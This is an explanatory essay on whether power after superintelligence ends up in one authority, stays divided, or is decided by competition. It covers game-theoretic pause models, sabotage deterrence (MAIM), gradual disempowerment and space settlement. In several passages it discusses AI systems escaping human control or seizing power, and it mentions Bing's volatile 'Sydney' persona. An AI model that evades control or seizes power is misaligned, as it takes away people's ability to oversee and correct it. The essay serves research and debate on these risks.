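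Successful treaties would not necessarily unite the world. States have greatly reduced their use of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without founding a world government, and the better such agreements work, the less states need one. A treaty bot that controlled a single type of weapon would be too limited to count as a singleton. States would create a singleton by agreement if they gave jointly built machines enough authority over enough subjects and could no longer overrule them. The boundary can be unclear. Assadi, for example, is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, its first constitution, in force from 1781 to 1789.

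### How far governments had got in 2026

The diplomacy of 2026 fell far short of this. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but neither gave anyone the power to overrule it. The White House accord with large AI companies is voluntary and does not bind any foreign government. The heads of AI companies who called for slower development were asking for coordination that did not yet exist. The inspectorate that Altman reportedly favoured would probably also have weak powers if it closely followed its model, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Assadi notes that the agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from countries it believes are seeking weapons, but cannot use force against them.

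A pause may not require shared authority, however. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that whether each state would do better by racing to superintelligence, whatever its rival did, depends on how bad states think losing control would be. The usual objection to a moratorium is that racing would always be the better choice. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

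In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, at a cost of C to both states. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to about 82 percent. The formulas then give three ranges:

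| Cost of losing control (C) | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races, even if the other pauses |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does |

In the lowest range, both states would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so both would gain from an authority that could punish racing. In the middle range, good verification might be enough, because each state wants to pause if it can trust the other to do the same. In the highest range, neither state needs assurance that the other will pause.

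The results change if one state is ahead. A leader with an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice will pause once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The rival will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, or a smaller advantage for the winner, makes pausing more attractive to both.

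When both states "pause" in this model, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, with no risk of losing control. The choice is therefore between a fast race and a perfectly safe one, rather than between a race and a ban. Governments deciding on a real moratorium could not count on it to solve alignment. The model also covers only two states making a single choice, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make pausing harder to sustain.

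Proponents of this view argue that governments increasingly see losing control as a serious danger. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and in 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Governments gave up much less by making these commitments than they would by giving up a chance at supremacy. The commitments don't show whether any government would put C at 1 or at 10, and in the model that difference determines whether evenly matched states race or pause.

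## The view that power will stay divided

People who expect power to stay divided mostly doubt that one AI project could leap far ahead of the others. If they are right, several powers will have superintelligence at about the same time. That division might not last, because powers that start out evenly matched can later merge, or fight until one of them wins. Arguments about how companies develop AI bear mainly on the transition, while arguments about defence and about distance in space bear more on what happens afterwards.

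### Innovation spread over many firms

In Bostrom's account, a project that starts small becomes better at improving AI than the rest of the world put together. The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued against this idea since 2008, asks how one project could plausibly get so far ahead when everyone else is already innovating as well as they can. He sees progress as the sum of many small improvements by many firms. These firms buy from one another, copy one another and hire one another's staff, and a firm that keeps its own discoveries secret still needs those of the others.

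Bostrom expects the gaps between AI projects to be like those between the countries that built nuclear weapons or rockets, which lasted years or decades. Hanson thinks such cases are exceptional. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he says that technologies rarely advance in very large jumps, that they rarely improve abilities broadly, and that a single project rarely keeps a powerful one secret for long. A project that took over the world would probably need all three at once. If each occurred with one technology in ten, independently of the others, only one in a thousand would combine them. But they may well be related. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that jumps and broad improvement seem closely linked, since an AI able to improve itself would progress fast. If every broad technology arrived in a jump, the figure in this example would be one in a hundred.

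In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson proposed a test that could change his mind. Big advances attract more citations than small ones. If a few machine learning papers collected a much larger share of citations than the top papers in other fields do, that would suggest AI advances in unusually large jumps. The test would miss valuable results that companies keep unpublished, since nobody can cite them. It also measures research by people, which may be a poor guide to research by AI.

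Hanson's argument is weaker once AI does most of the research. A company running a million AI researchers might well out-innovate everyone else, unless its rivals could run a similar number, so a lot depends on how large the gap between developers is at that point. Even if he is right about firms, his argument supports only the claim that power will stay divided during the transition, because governments whose firms are evenly matched can still merge.

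### Many services instead of one machine

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) expects superintelligence to take the form of *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that each do particular tasks, and objects to imagining it as one machine with goals of its own. Developing AI is itself a set of tasks, such as proposing designs, testing them and monitoring the results. As AI improves, it can take over more of these tasks until it does nearly all of them. This would produce an intelligence explosion without any machine rewriting itself.

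Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which could have more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person and still only translate. The systems that developed it would be separate from it, and people would decide what to develop next.

Drexler's model is better evidence that there will be many AI systems than that power will stay divided. If he is right, there may be no single AI agent in a position to seize power, but one government could still own all the services. He accepts that his model fits centralised as well as decentralised development, and that accelerating progress could strongly concentrate capabilities. He also gives an example of how centralisation helps a developer, which can learn from millions of miles of driving a day by pooling data from all its self-driving cars.

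Later developments have made this difference more important. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises his report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. A retrospective on the report, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, extends the services picture to foundation models and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. This may describe the technology well, but if thousands of services run on three companies' foundation models, those companies can cut them off.

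### AI monotheism and AI polytheism

Writers on AI have borrowed religious terms for the two outcomes. Under *AI monotheism*, one system controls everything, so property and law survive only if it allows them. Under *AI polytheism*, many systems of roughly comparable power compete and trade. There could be a handful, each watching the others, or enough to form something like a market.

Whether power stays divided depends partly on how the leader's head start compares with the speed of improvement. Suppose two projects double in ability every d months, and one is L months ahead. The leader is always 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival. With a six-month lead, that is about 1.4 times if ability doubles every year, but 64 times if it doubles every month. Doubling every month may be hard to achieve. If each new model takes three to six months to train, the leader can train only one or two new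 generations in six months. And if every improvement makes the next one harder to find, the leader slows down first and its rivals catch up. An AI that could learn without a new training run would avoid some of these delays, so one project could still pull far ahead.

A leader that could beat every rival separately might still lose to all of them together. If it has 40 percent of the world's military power and three rivals have 20 percent each, an alliance of the three outmatches it. European states formed coalitions of this kind against Louis XIV and Napoleon. But such alliances can fail. In the third century BC, the kingdom of Qin conquered its six rivals one after another and united China, partly because the rivals did not stay allied.

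Balancing could keep power divided, because whenever one actor pulls ahead, the others have a reason to combine against it. They would have to notice the lead in time, though, and fear the leader more than they distrust one another. The balance could also end peacefully if AI systems that were good at bargaining agreed to divide resources in proportion to their strength and built a common enforcer to uphold the deal. That could turn them into a singleton.

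### Defensive technology

A balance of power is easier to maintain when defending is easier than attacking. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, based a programme on this idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it *d/acc*, where "acc" means acceleration and the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect them without giving anyone power over others. These include vaccines, air filters that stop infections, software proven to lack certain flaws, and tools that help people judge what is true online. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer, as an example of defence helping freedom.

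Buterin doesn't expect AI polytheism to last on its own. Ethereum's developers tried to prevent any one program from running most of the network, and the share of the most popular one, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to below 45 percent. The change took deliberate effort by people who could still persuade others to switch. Buterin worries that the strongest superintelligence might pull ahead very quickly, and that nobody could restore the balance once AI systems were more powerful than people.

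Defensive technology can sustain a plural order only while defence keeps its advantage. Drexler is hopeful because defenders could use superintelligent services to prepare before any dangerous AI agent existed. But an AI that helps defenders find software flaws can also help attackers find the same flaws, and nobody knows which side superintelligence would help more.

### Limits of knowledge and legitimacy

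Even a superintelligence with no equal might struggle to manage the world alone. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) call an AI "solipsistic" if its developers build it as if the rest of the world would not react to it. They imagine three AI booking systems in San Francisco that each make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking. Each system does its own task well, but fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables.

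The standard mathematical model of a learning machine assumes a fixed probability, P(s′|s, a), that the world moves to state s′ if the machine takes action a in state s. Once people and other machines respond to the machine's policy π, its general way of behaving, that probability depends on the policy too and becomes P_π(s′|s, a). A machine that exploits a pattern in old data gives everyone else a reason to change the pattern. More capable machines exploit patterns more thoroughly, so they may provoke larger changes.

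Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a very clever machine could predict all this, partly because nobody has past data on a world in which that machine is already at work. People who know that a machine is predicting their behaviour may also change it in response. The possible combinations of actions by people, institutions and other machines are too numerous to model in full. Assuming that everyone else's behaviour stays fixed would make the calculation manageable, but it would repeat the original mistake.

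They add that perfect prediction would not be enough in an open society. People there expect to be able to challenge decisions, hear the reasons for them, and contribute facts that only they know. When they see an arrangement as illegitimate, they resist it, work around it or withdraw, and it stops working.

These are mainly reasons to think a lone superintelligence would govern badly, but it could still govern. Legitimacy matters most to a ruler that needs people's cooperation, and a ruler with loyal machines in place of soldiers and officials might need very little. The limits on what a ruler can know are harder to escape. It could make its subjects easier to predict by leaving them fewer choices, or it could let them make most decisions themselves, as Bostrom's almost undetectable singleton would. Either way, one authority would remain at the top. Trivedi and colleagues argue for a different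 way of designing AI, and they do not forecast that power will stay divided.

A short essay from Weird Economies takes the distrust of central control much further. It proposes overlapping governance platforms that balance one another with no sovereign above them. Many intelligences would run these platforms, and no person or institution could understand or control them. People would trust them to stay in equilibrium, as they have long trusted ecosystems. Ecosystems often recover from shocks, but species in them still die out, so a stable balance among the governing intelligences might not protect the people who lived under it.

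### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rival states, in practice mainly the United States and China, might also keep power divided by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looked like a bid to dominate the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state trying to stop a rival's bid for supremacy might start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to back down. If each government expects its rival to destroy a bid for supremacy before it succeeds, it has little reason to make one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a standoff like this may be the default, and that the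 threat of attack alone might lead countries to police their own projects.

For this to work, both sides must know what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects such systems to need months to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice and intervene.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, thinks this line comes too late. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the step from automated programming, which nobody would attack, to a decisive weapon could be very short. Companies may also approach the line gradually, with each model speeding up research a little more than the last, so that no single day seems to justify an attack. Developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be, and they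 can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal's supporters acknowledge.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand them under threat of attack. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to strike when its rival crosses the line unless it can detect the crossing, and it may need inspections to do that. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be closer to blackmail and carry a greater risk of war.

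Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. If an attacker corrupts a model in training, the developers can restore an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. MIRI doubts that a government would give up a chance to dominate the world, or to avoid domination by someone else, because a rival could delay its project. The rival might then have to threaten wider destruction. MIRI prefers an earlier red line that is easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, although this would delay some of AI's benefits.

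Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even without MAIM. They see MAIM as a way to turn this dangerous impulse into a steadier arrangement. That is a good reason to work on the arrangement, but it doesn't make a rival's progress any easier to see.

Sabotage may keep power divided even if it does not stop anyone from building superintelligence. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. MIRI takes this as a sign that sabotage cannot prevent superintelligence. Sabotage would also keep the two countries roughly level if it slowed them equally, but a handful of games is weak evidence about real governments. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. If it worked as planned, power would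 stay divided during the transition, and later arrangements would remain open.

### Distance in space

Once people or their machines live far from Earth, distance itself becomes an obstacle to unity. Messages travel no faster than light, which sets a minimum delay:

| Distance | Message one way | Message and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
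| Across the Milky Way | About 100,000 years | About 200,000 years |

The right-hand column gives the shortest possible time between an event and the arrival of an order responding to it, since news must reach the capital before an order can travel back. People on Mars could manage with this delay. When letters took months to arrive, Britain ruled much of India by leaving many decisions to officials on the spot. But an AI that thought 1,000 times faster than a person would experience a 45-minute wait roughly as a person experiences a month.

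Enforcing an order takes longer than sending it. Suppose settlers near Proxima Centauri rebel, and the capital's ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light. News of the rebellion would reach the capital after 4.2 years and the ships would need another 42, so they would arrive more than 46 years after it began. If the settlers were on the far side of the galaxy, the ships would arrive after about 1.1 million years. The settlers could use that time to prepare.

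The philosopher Émile Torres argued in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) that settling space would make war between settlements likely. Isolated populations would develop different bodies, beliefs and technologies, and would struggle to understand one another's intentions. No central authority could protect them, so each might see a reason to strike first. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney also warned that settlers who could move asteroids could aim them at Earth, and that expansion into space would multiply the dangers of a world without a common government.

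Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that distant colonies could keep the same values without communicating. Each expedition would carry a digital record of the original values, perhaps inside complete AI minds, and would use error correction to preserve it. The simplest method is to store several copies and use the majority version of each digit. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and adding copies reduces this very quickly. Two colonies that met after a million years might have different habits, but both could resolve disagreements by a procedure they had carried from the start. A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could avoid most of the problem by settling a few nearby solar systems and staying in touch.

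Torres and Deudney expect settlers to change as human populations do, whereas Finnveden and colleagues describe what AI-run colonies could do if their founders wanted stability. Both could be right about the settlers they have in mind. Even machines that preserve a record exactly may apply it differently, because colonies will learn different things. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about preventing this drift than about preserving the record. One of their suggestions is to start up unchanged copies of the original AI to judge difficult cases.

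Identical values would not keep the peace if they led each colony to put its own safety first. Error correction can also only preserve unity that exists at launch. If the United States, China and several companies each sent expeditions, it would preserve their differences just as well. So distance is a strong reason to expect a lasting plural order if several independent powers settle space, but a much weaker one if a single power does.

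*AGI and Lock-in* notes that a dominant institution could stop others from leaving to colonise uninhabited space. It might not need to conquer them if it controlled the launch routes or most of the energy needed for starships. Once established around a distant star, settlers might be very hard to remove, because attackers would have to cross light years with few supplies. Several powers could therefore continue to share the Earth while one of them owned nearly everything beyond it.

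Without a blockade, being first might matter less. Suppose the first settler's ships travel at 50 percent of the speed of light and set out ten years before a rival's, which travel at 51 percent. The rival catches up after 500 years, about 255 light years from Earth, and reaches everything farther away first. The galaxy is hundreds of times wider than that. But if everyone's ships travel at almost the speed of light, the rival can hardly gain on the first settler, and even a short head start could decide who reaches the distant stars first. With slower ships, a power that wanted the whole galaxy might have to keep better-equipped rivals at home until its own ships had arrived. At a tenth of the speed of light, that could take a million years.

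## The view that competition, and no government, will decide

Even if power stays divided among rivals, none of them may control the world's direction. Each might adopt whatever keeps it level with the others, and together they might produce a world none of them wanted. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future.

A compromise between rival powers would not count as an evolutionary future, even if it fully satisfied none of them, because they would still have chosen it. Competition that somebody sets up on purpose, such as a market that a government creates to lower prices, would not count either. The definition leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad, because it compares the outcome with what the dominant actors would have picked beforehand, and their choice might have been worse.

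### Why foragers became farmers

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, most foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. Jared Diamond, who writes on the history of human societies, called farming the worst mistake our species ever made. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it. A band that saw the drawbacks and refused to farm would probably have stayed healthier for a while and then lost its land.

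Competition can trap people in a way of life they dislike, because those who leave it lose out to those who stay. The industrial revolution eventually changed farming societies. If technology one day stops advancing, no similar revolution will follow, and whatever practices are advantageous at that point could stay dominant indefinitely.

Competition can also change what the winners want. Suppose digital minds do most of the world's work, make most of its decisions, and can copy and modify themselves. Minds that work harder, whether from joy or from fear of failing, might get more copies. For example, suppose workers who never rest leave 1 percent more copies per generation than workers who take time off. If the two groups start out equal, those who never rest outnumber the others by about 145 to one after 500 generations. At one generation a day, that takes less than a year and a half. Somebody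 might then found a world government and end the competition, but nearly all the minds choosing the future would be ones that never rest, and they might see no reason to change that.

Rich societies keep many practices that make them less competitive, so people who live in them may find this view hard to believe. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it might make them more competitive. Assadi thinks the freedom to keep such practices could be temporary, for two reasons. First, most people now live far above subsistence, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a growing population could then make people poor again. Second, technology now changes so fast that the institutions best suited to one stage don't have time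 to drive out the others before the next stage arrives. If technical change slowed down, the best-suited institutions would drive out the others.

The argument about population looks weak for humans, since birth rates have fallen in most of the world, but it is much stronger for minds that anyone with a computer could copy.

### From starships to fish farms

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how competition would affect settlers spreading from star to star. He assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Settlers land, build up resources and launch "seeds", which found the next settlements. Many seeds break down on the way or hit dust. If each settlement launches N seeds and one in A survives the trip, each settlement at the uncrowded frontier has N/A successors on average.

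Staying longer at a star increases N but delays departure. Suppose one seed in 100 survives. One group waits 100 years at each star, launches 1,000 seeds and founds ten settlements. Another leaves after 60 years with 100 seeds and founds one. The second group never grows, but it gains 40 years at every stop, so after ten stops it is 400 years ahead. In general, settlers with N/A above one can leave earlier with fewer seeds without dying out. The settlers at the very front therefore end up being those who travel as fast as they can while keeping N/A at one.

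Those settlers will care mainly about staying at the front. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences will try to catch up with the front instead of building a lasting civilisation.

Competition needs many generations of settlers to decide the outcome. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts the short hops Hanson describes with long-range settlement, which involves few generations and so gives selection less time to work. The settlers must also be free to follow different strategies. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A civilisation that agreed on enforceable rules before its first ships left might avoid the race.

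Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) applied similar reasoning to ordinary work. He described two possible futures for people whose minds run on computers. In one, they replace more and more of their mental functions with specialised modules that work better, until nobody conscious is left. In the other, they remain conscious but give up play, art and friendship, because these no longer help them compete. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could reliably prevent such outcomes, since an agency with rivals might fall behind if it tried.

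The most general statement of this view is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which is on Assadi's recommended reading list in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and if they all do, they all earn nothing.

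Alexander thinks many contests work this way, because those who sacrifice some other value to win tend to replace those who will not. Spare resources, physical limits and cooperation have held the process back so far, but he fears that technology will weaken some of these restraints. He hoped for a superintelligence that shared human values and was strong enough to limit competition everywhere. Like Bostrom, he came to favour a singleton because he feared what would happen without one.

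### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from institutions that exist today, whereas the scenarios so far involve star travel or minds that nobody has built. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves gradually, no AI system plots to seize power, and each system does what its owner asks.

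People steer economies, cultures and states deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions also serve people because they cannot run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. People spend the wages they earn, so businesses have to make things that people want. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers and close human oversight will lose to firms that don't. Wages will then shrink, and so will household spending unless people get money some other way.

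At first this might look like success. People could live well on investments or government payments while controlling an ever smaller share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. It becomes *absolute* when people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In a simple model that the paper illustrates, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

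Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce, pass on and respond to most cultural material, a belief could do people much more harm and still spread. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make some other companies' models behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so it is only weak evidence of what a culture run by machines might be like.

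States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens, and political scientists have found that this makes it easier to ignore what citizens want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be similar, and one with AI police would also have less to fear from a revolt. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend new laws, draft them and interpret existing ones.

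Norway is a reason not to push the comparison with oil too far. It became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. But Norway still needs its people to run the country, so we can't tell from its example whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed its people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from a bad economy can move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government while the government depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

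*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as an unintended risk that involves many AI systems. It traces a path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive, and concludes that much of the remedy is to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met. These measures would prevent destitution but could still leave people without influence.

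*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This assumption could fail, because people who lost their incomes might riot, vote for bans, or stop buying the products that pay for AI research, long before machines could run everything. An interruption in one country might not be enough, though, because countries that carried on would gain an advantage over it.

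Much depends on whether people can delegate work to AI without giving up control of it. If an AI adviser that faithfully pursues its owner's interests costs no more and works no worse than any other, the owner can hand over nearly every decision and still get what he wants. Alexander's idea of an AI delegate for each citizen relies on something like this. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that aligning individual systems is enough, because AI work may be too fast and complex to oversee, and competition puts people who slow it down to check it at a disadvantage. Even if they are wrong, faithful advisers would do little for people who owned nothing and whose votes no longer mattered.

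### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could in principle let people choose their future.

A world government could ban practices that would win in competition but that people do not want. If every country had to let its digital workers rest, no country would fall behind the others by doing so.

**Strong multilateral coordination** could do the same without a common ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting spot and moved one over each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. Rival states would find this harder, because bluffing and broken promises already hinder their bargaining.

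A strong defensive advantage would let a society ignore its competitors. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them by sea. The distance between stars might protect space settlers in a similar way.

Each of these makes it possible to avoid an evolutionary future, but none guarantees it. A world government could misuse its power or fall. Assadi notes that even a million years of unity would be a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

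### A lower bound

Anyone willing to put a probability on each condition can combine them. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

Here are two invented sets of estimates:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a world government | 40% | 90% |
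| Chance of strong coordination if there is no world government | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that all three are absent | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = about 29% | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% |

Assadi wants to show that someone who dismisses an evolutionary future needs to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. The person in case B, for example, gets a low number mainly by being 90 percent sure of a world government. Assadi does not argue for any particular number.

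The probabilities have to be conditional because the conditions may share causes. If the world fails to unite because rivals cannot verify each other's promises, they will probably struggle to coordinate as well. If this lowers the chance of coordination in case A from 30 to 15 percent, the result rises to about 36 percent.

These figures also assume that people neither die out nor lose control to AI first. If there is a 20 percent chance that one of these happens, the 29 percent in case A falls to about 24 percent.

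The calculation gives a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. Assadi says one might take this view because it is hard to see what else could prevent such a future. If an evolutionary future were only 50 percent likely without the three conditions, the bound in case A would fall from 29 percent to about 15 percent.

A bad outcome may not be inevitable, because competition sometimes favours what people want. Kulveit and colleagues observe that natural selection often improves animals' welfare as a side effect, because healthy, well-fed animals are more likely to reproduce. Similarly, if happy workers turned out to be the most productive, competition might lead to a world that many people would have chosen.

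Selection also requires that competitors differ and that some of them are replaced. If four powers divided the world and none ever fell, selection would have little effect. But even two powers can force each other into an arms race that neither wants, so having few competitors protects their values better than their way of life.

### Patient competitors

Competition might also not favour some values over others, because patient agents with almost any long-term goal have the same reason to compete now. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and says Paul Christiano elaborated it in 2013. Suppose one civilisation wants only to spread, while another wants its people to live well. The second can behave exactly like the first while the first is a threat, and pursue good lives once it is safe.

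In space, settlers might lose very little by the delay. Suppose a settlement uses everything it produces in its first 1,000 years to launch the next ships, and its star then shines for another 5 billion years. By launching first and living well afterwards, the settlers give up about one five-millionth of the star's lifetime. They could also keep pace with Hanson's frontier. His stragglers hurry after the front because they still want what their ancestors wanted, but a civilisation could plan from the start for some of its people to stay behind and enjoy what they had settled.

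The plan works only if a safe period eventually arrives, because while rivals are still dangerous, whoever stops competing first may lose everything. The argument therefore relies on one of Assadi's three conditions holding later on, most likely a strong defensive advantage. It suggests that people's values might survive a long period of competition before then.

Assadi cites Brian Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) as a more sceptical treatment. One reason for doubt is *value drift*, an unintended change in goals over time. A civilisation that acts for a million years as if it cared only about expansion may come to care about nothing else. Careful copying and error correction could reduce this danger, but a rival that only ever wanted to expand would not need to spend resources on them.

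Competition would also select for patience. Most people want good lives for themselves and their children, and would not postpone them for a million years to secure a distant future. If only those willing to wait that long survive, the future will belong to people with very unusual priorities, even if competition does not affect what they are waiting for.

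## The view that one authority will protect many different societies

Competition can push people into lives they never chose, but a government strong enough to stop it could do the same. Some writers hope to avoid both dangers with a central government that has only a few powers. It would keep the peace and protect anyone who wanted to leave their community, but otherwise let communities live as they liked.

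Bostrom's almost undetectable machine, which stops a monastery state and a libertarian port city from conquering each other, is one version of this idea. An older version is the "framework for utopia" that the American philosopher Robert Nozick presents at the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Writers now often call such an order a *meta-utopia*, because people in it can try out many different utopias. Max Ramsahoye's *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (2026) argues that meta-utopia has come closest to being a consensus view of a good society after AGI. This claim is about a few research communities concerned with AI and progress, and most of the world has never considered the question.

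### Nozick's framework

Nozick thought people differ too much for any one community to suit them all. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Essential Scholars, 2023) describes how he illustrated this with a long list of dissimilar people, including Elizabeth Taylor.

He then offers a thought experiment in which you could create a world by imagining it, and everyone in it could leave for a world that they imagined. If you made yourself king and everyone else your servant, your subjects would leave and imagine the same world without you. A world lasts only if its members can't think of a better one that would also last, so it has to treat each of them at least as well as other worlds would.

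Nozick wants a minimal state to protect this freedom, one that guards people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. People could found a commune or a theocracy and live by rules that the state could not impose on everyone. Their main protection would be the ability to leave. In *Exit Voice and Empire*, the blogger srconstantin (2014) explains that leaving is attractive because it is quick and peaceful, whereas changing a group from within takes persuasion and coalition-building.

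Real communities are harder to leave than imaginary worlds. Thousand Nations' *The Framework Is Libertarian but Any Community Within It Need Not Be* (2009) points out that moving is costly, that learning about the alternatives takes effort, and that communities affect one another, so somebody has to settle their disputes.

The right to leave a community does not include a right to enter another. Nozick imagines 26 men and 26 women who all rank the opposite sex in the same order. The two ranked last marry each other only because everyone they preferred has already married someone else. He says they still marry voluntarily, because the others had a right to choose as they did. By the same reasoning, a woman stays in her community voluntarily even if she hates it and every other community has turned her away.

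### Alexander's Archipelago

Scott Alexander gives the top layer more duties in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines a chain of uninhabited islands where any group of like-minded people can found a colony under its own charter. A united government, UniGov, runs a shared military that stops colonies from invading one another or ruining one another's climate. It also stops them from broadcasting to neighbours who don't want to listen.

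UniGov gives anyone who wants to leave a community a free flight to another, and its capital accepts everybody, so people always have somewhere to go. It teaches every child about the other communities. It also taxes people who use one community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

Alexander himself doubted that exit would achieve much in practice. Americans can easily move to another state, and many could move to Canada, but few do for political reasons, because their jobs, families and friends keep them where they are. There is also no empty archipelago to settle. Superintelligence might provide one, in space or in virtual worlds, and make moving easy, but it would not make a person's friends want to come along.

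### Keeping the peace

The authority is meant to protect different societies without judging which way of life is best. Even preventing war makes this difficult. If a few people with a good AI could design a weapon capable of killing billions, the authority would have to inspect every community, including those that had moved away to escape computers and strangers. It would also have to stop anyone from building a superintelligence that could overpower it. A community devoted to creating the greatest possible mind would see this as a ban on its way of life. Most people would probably accept the ban for the sake of survival, but they would be ranking survival above that community's ideal.

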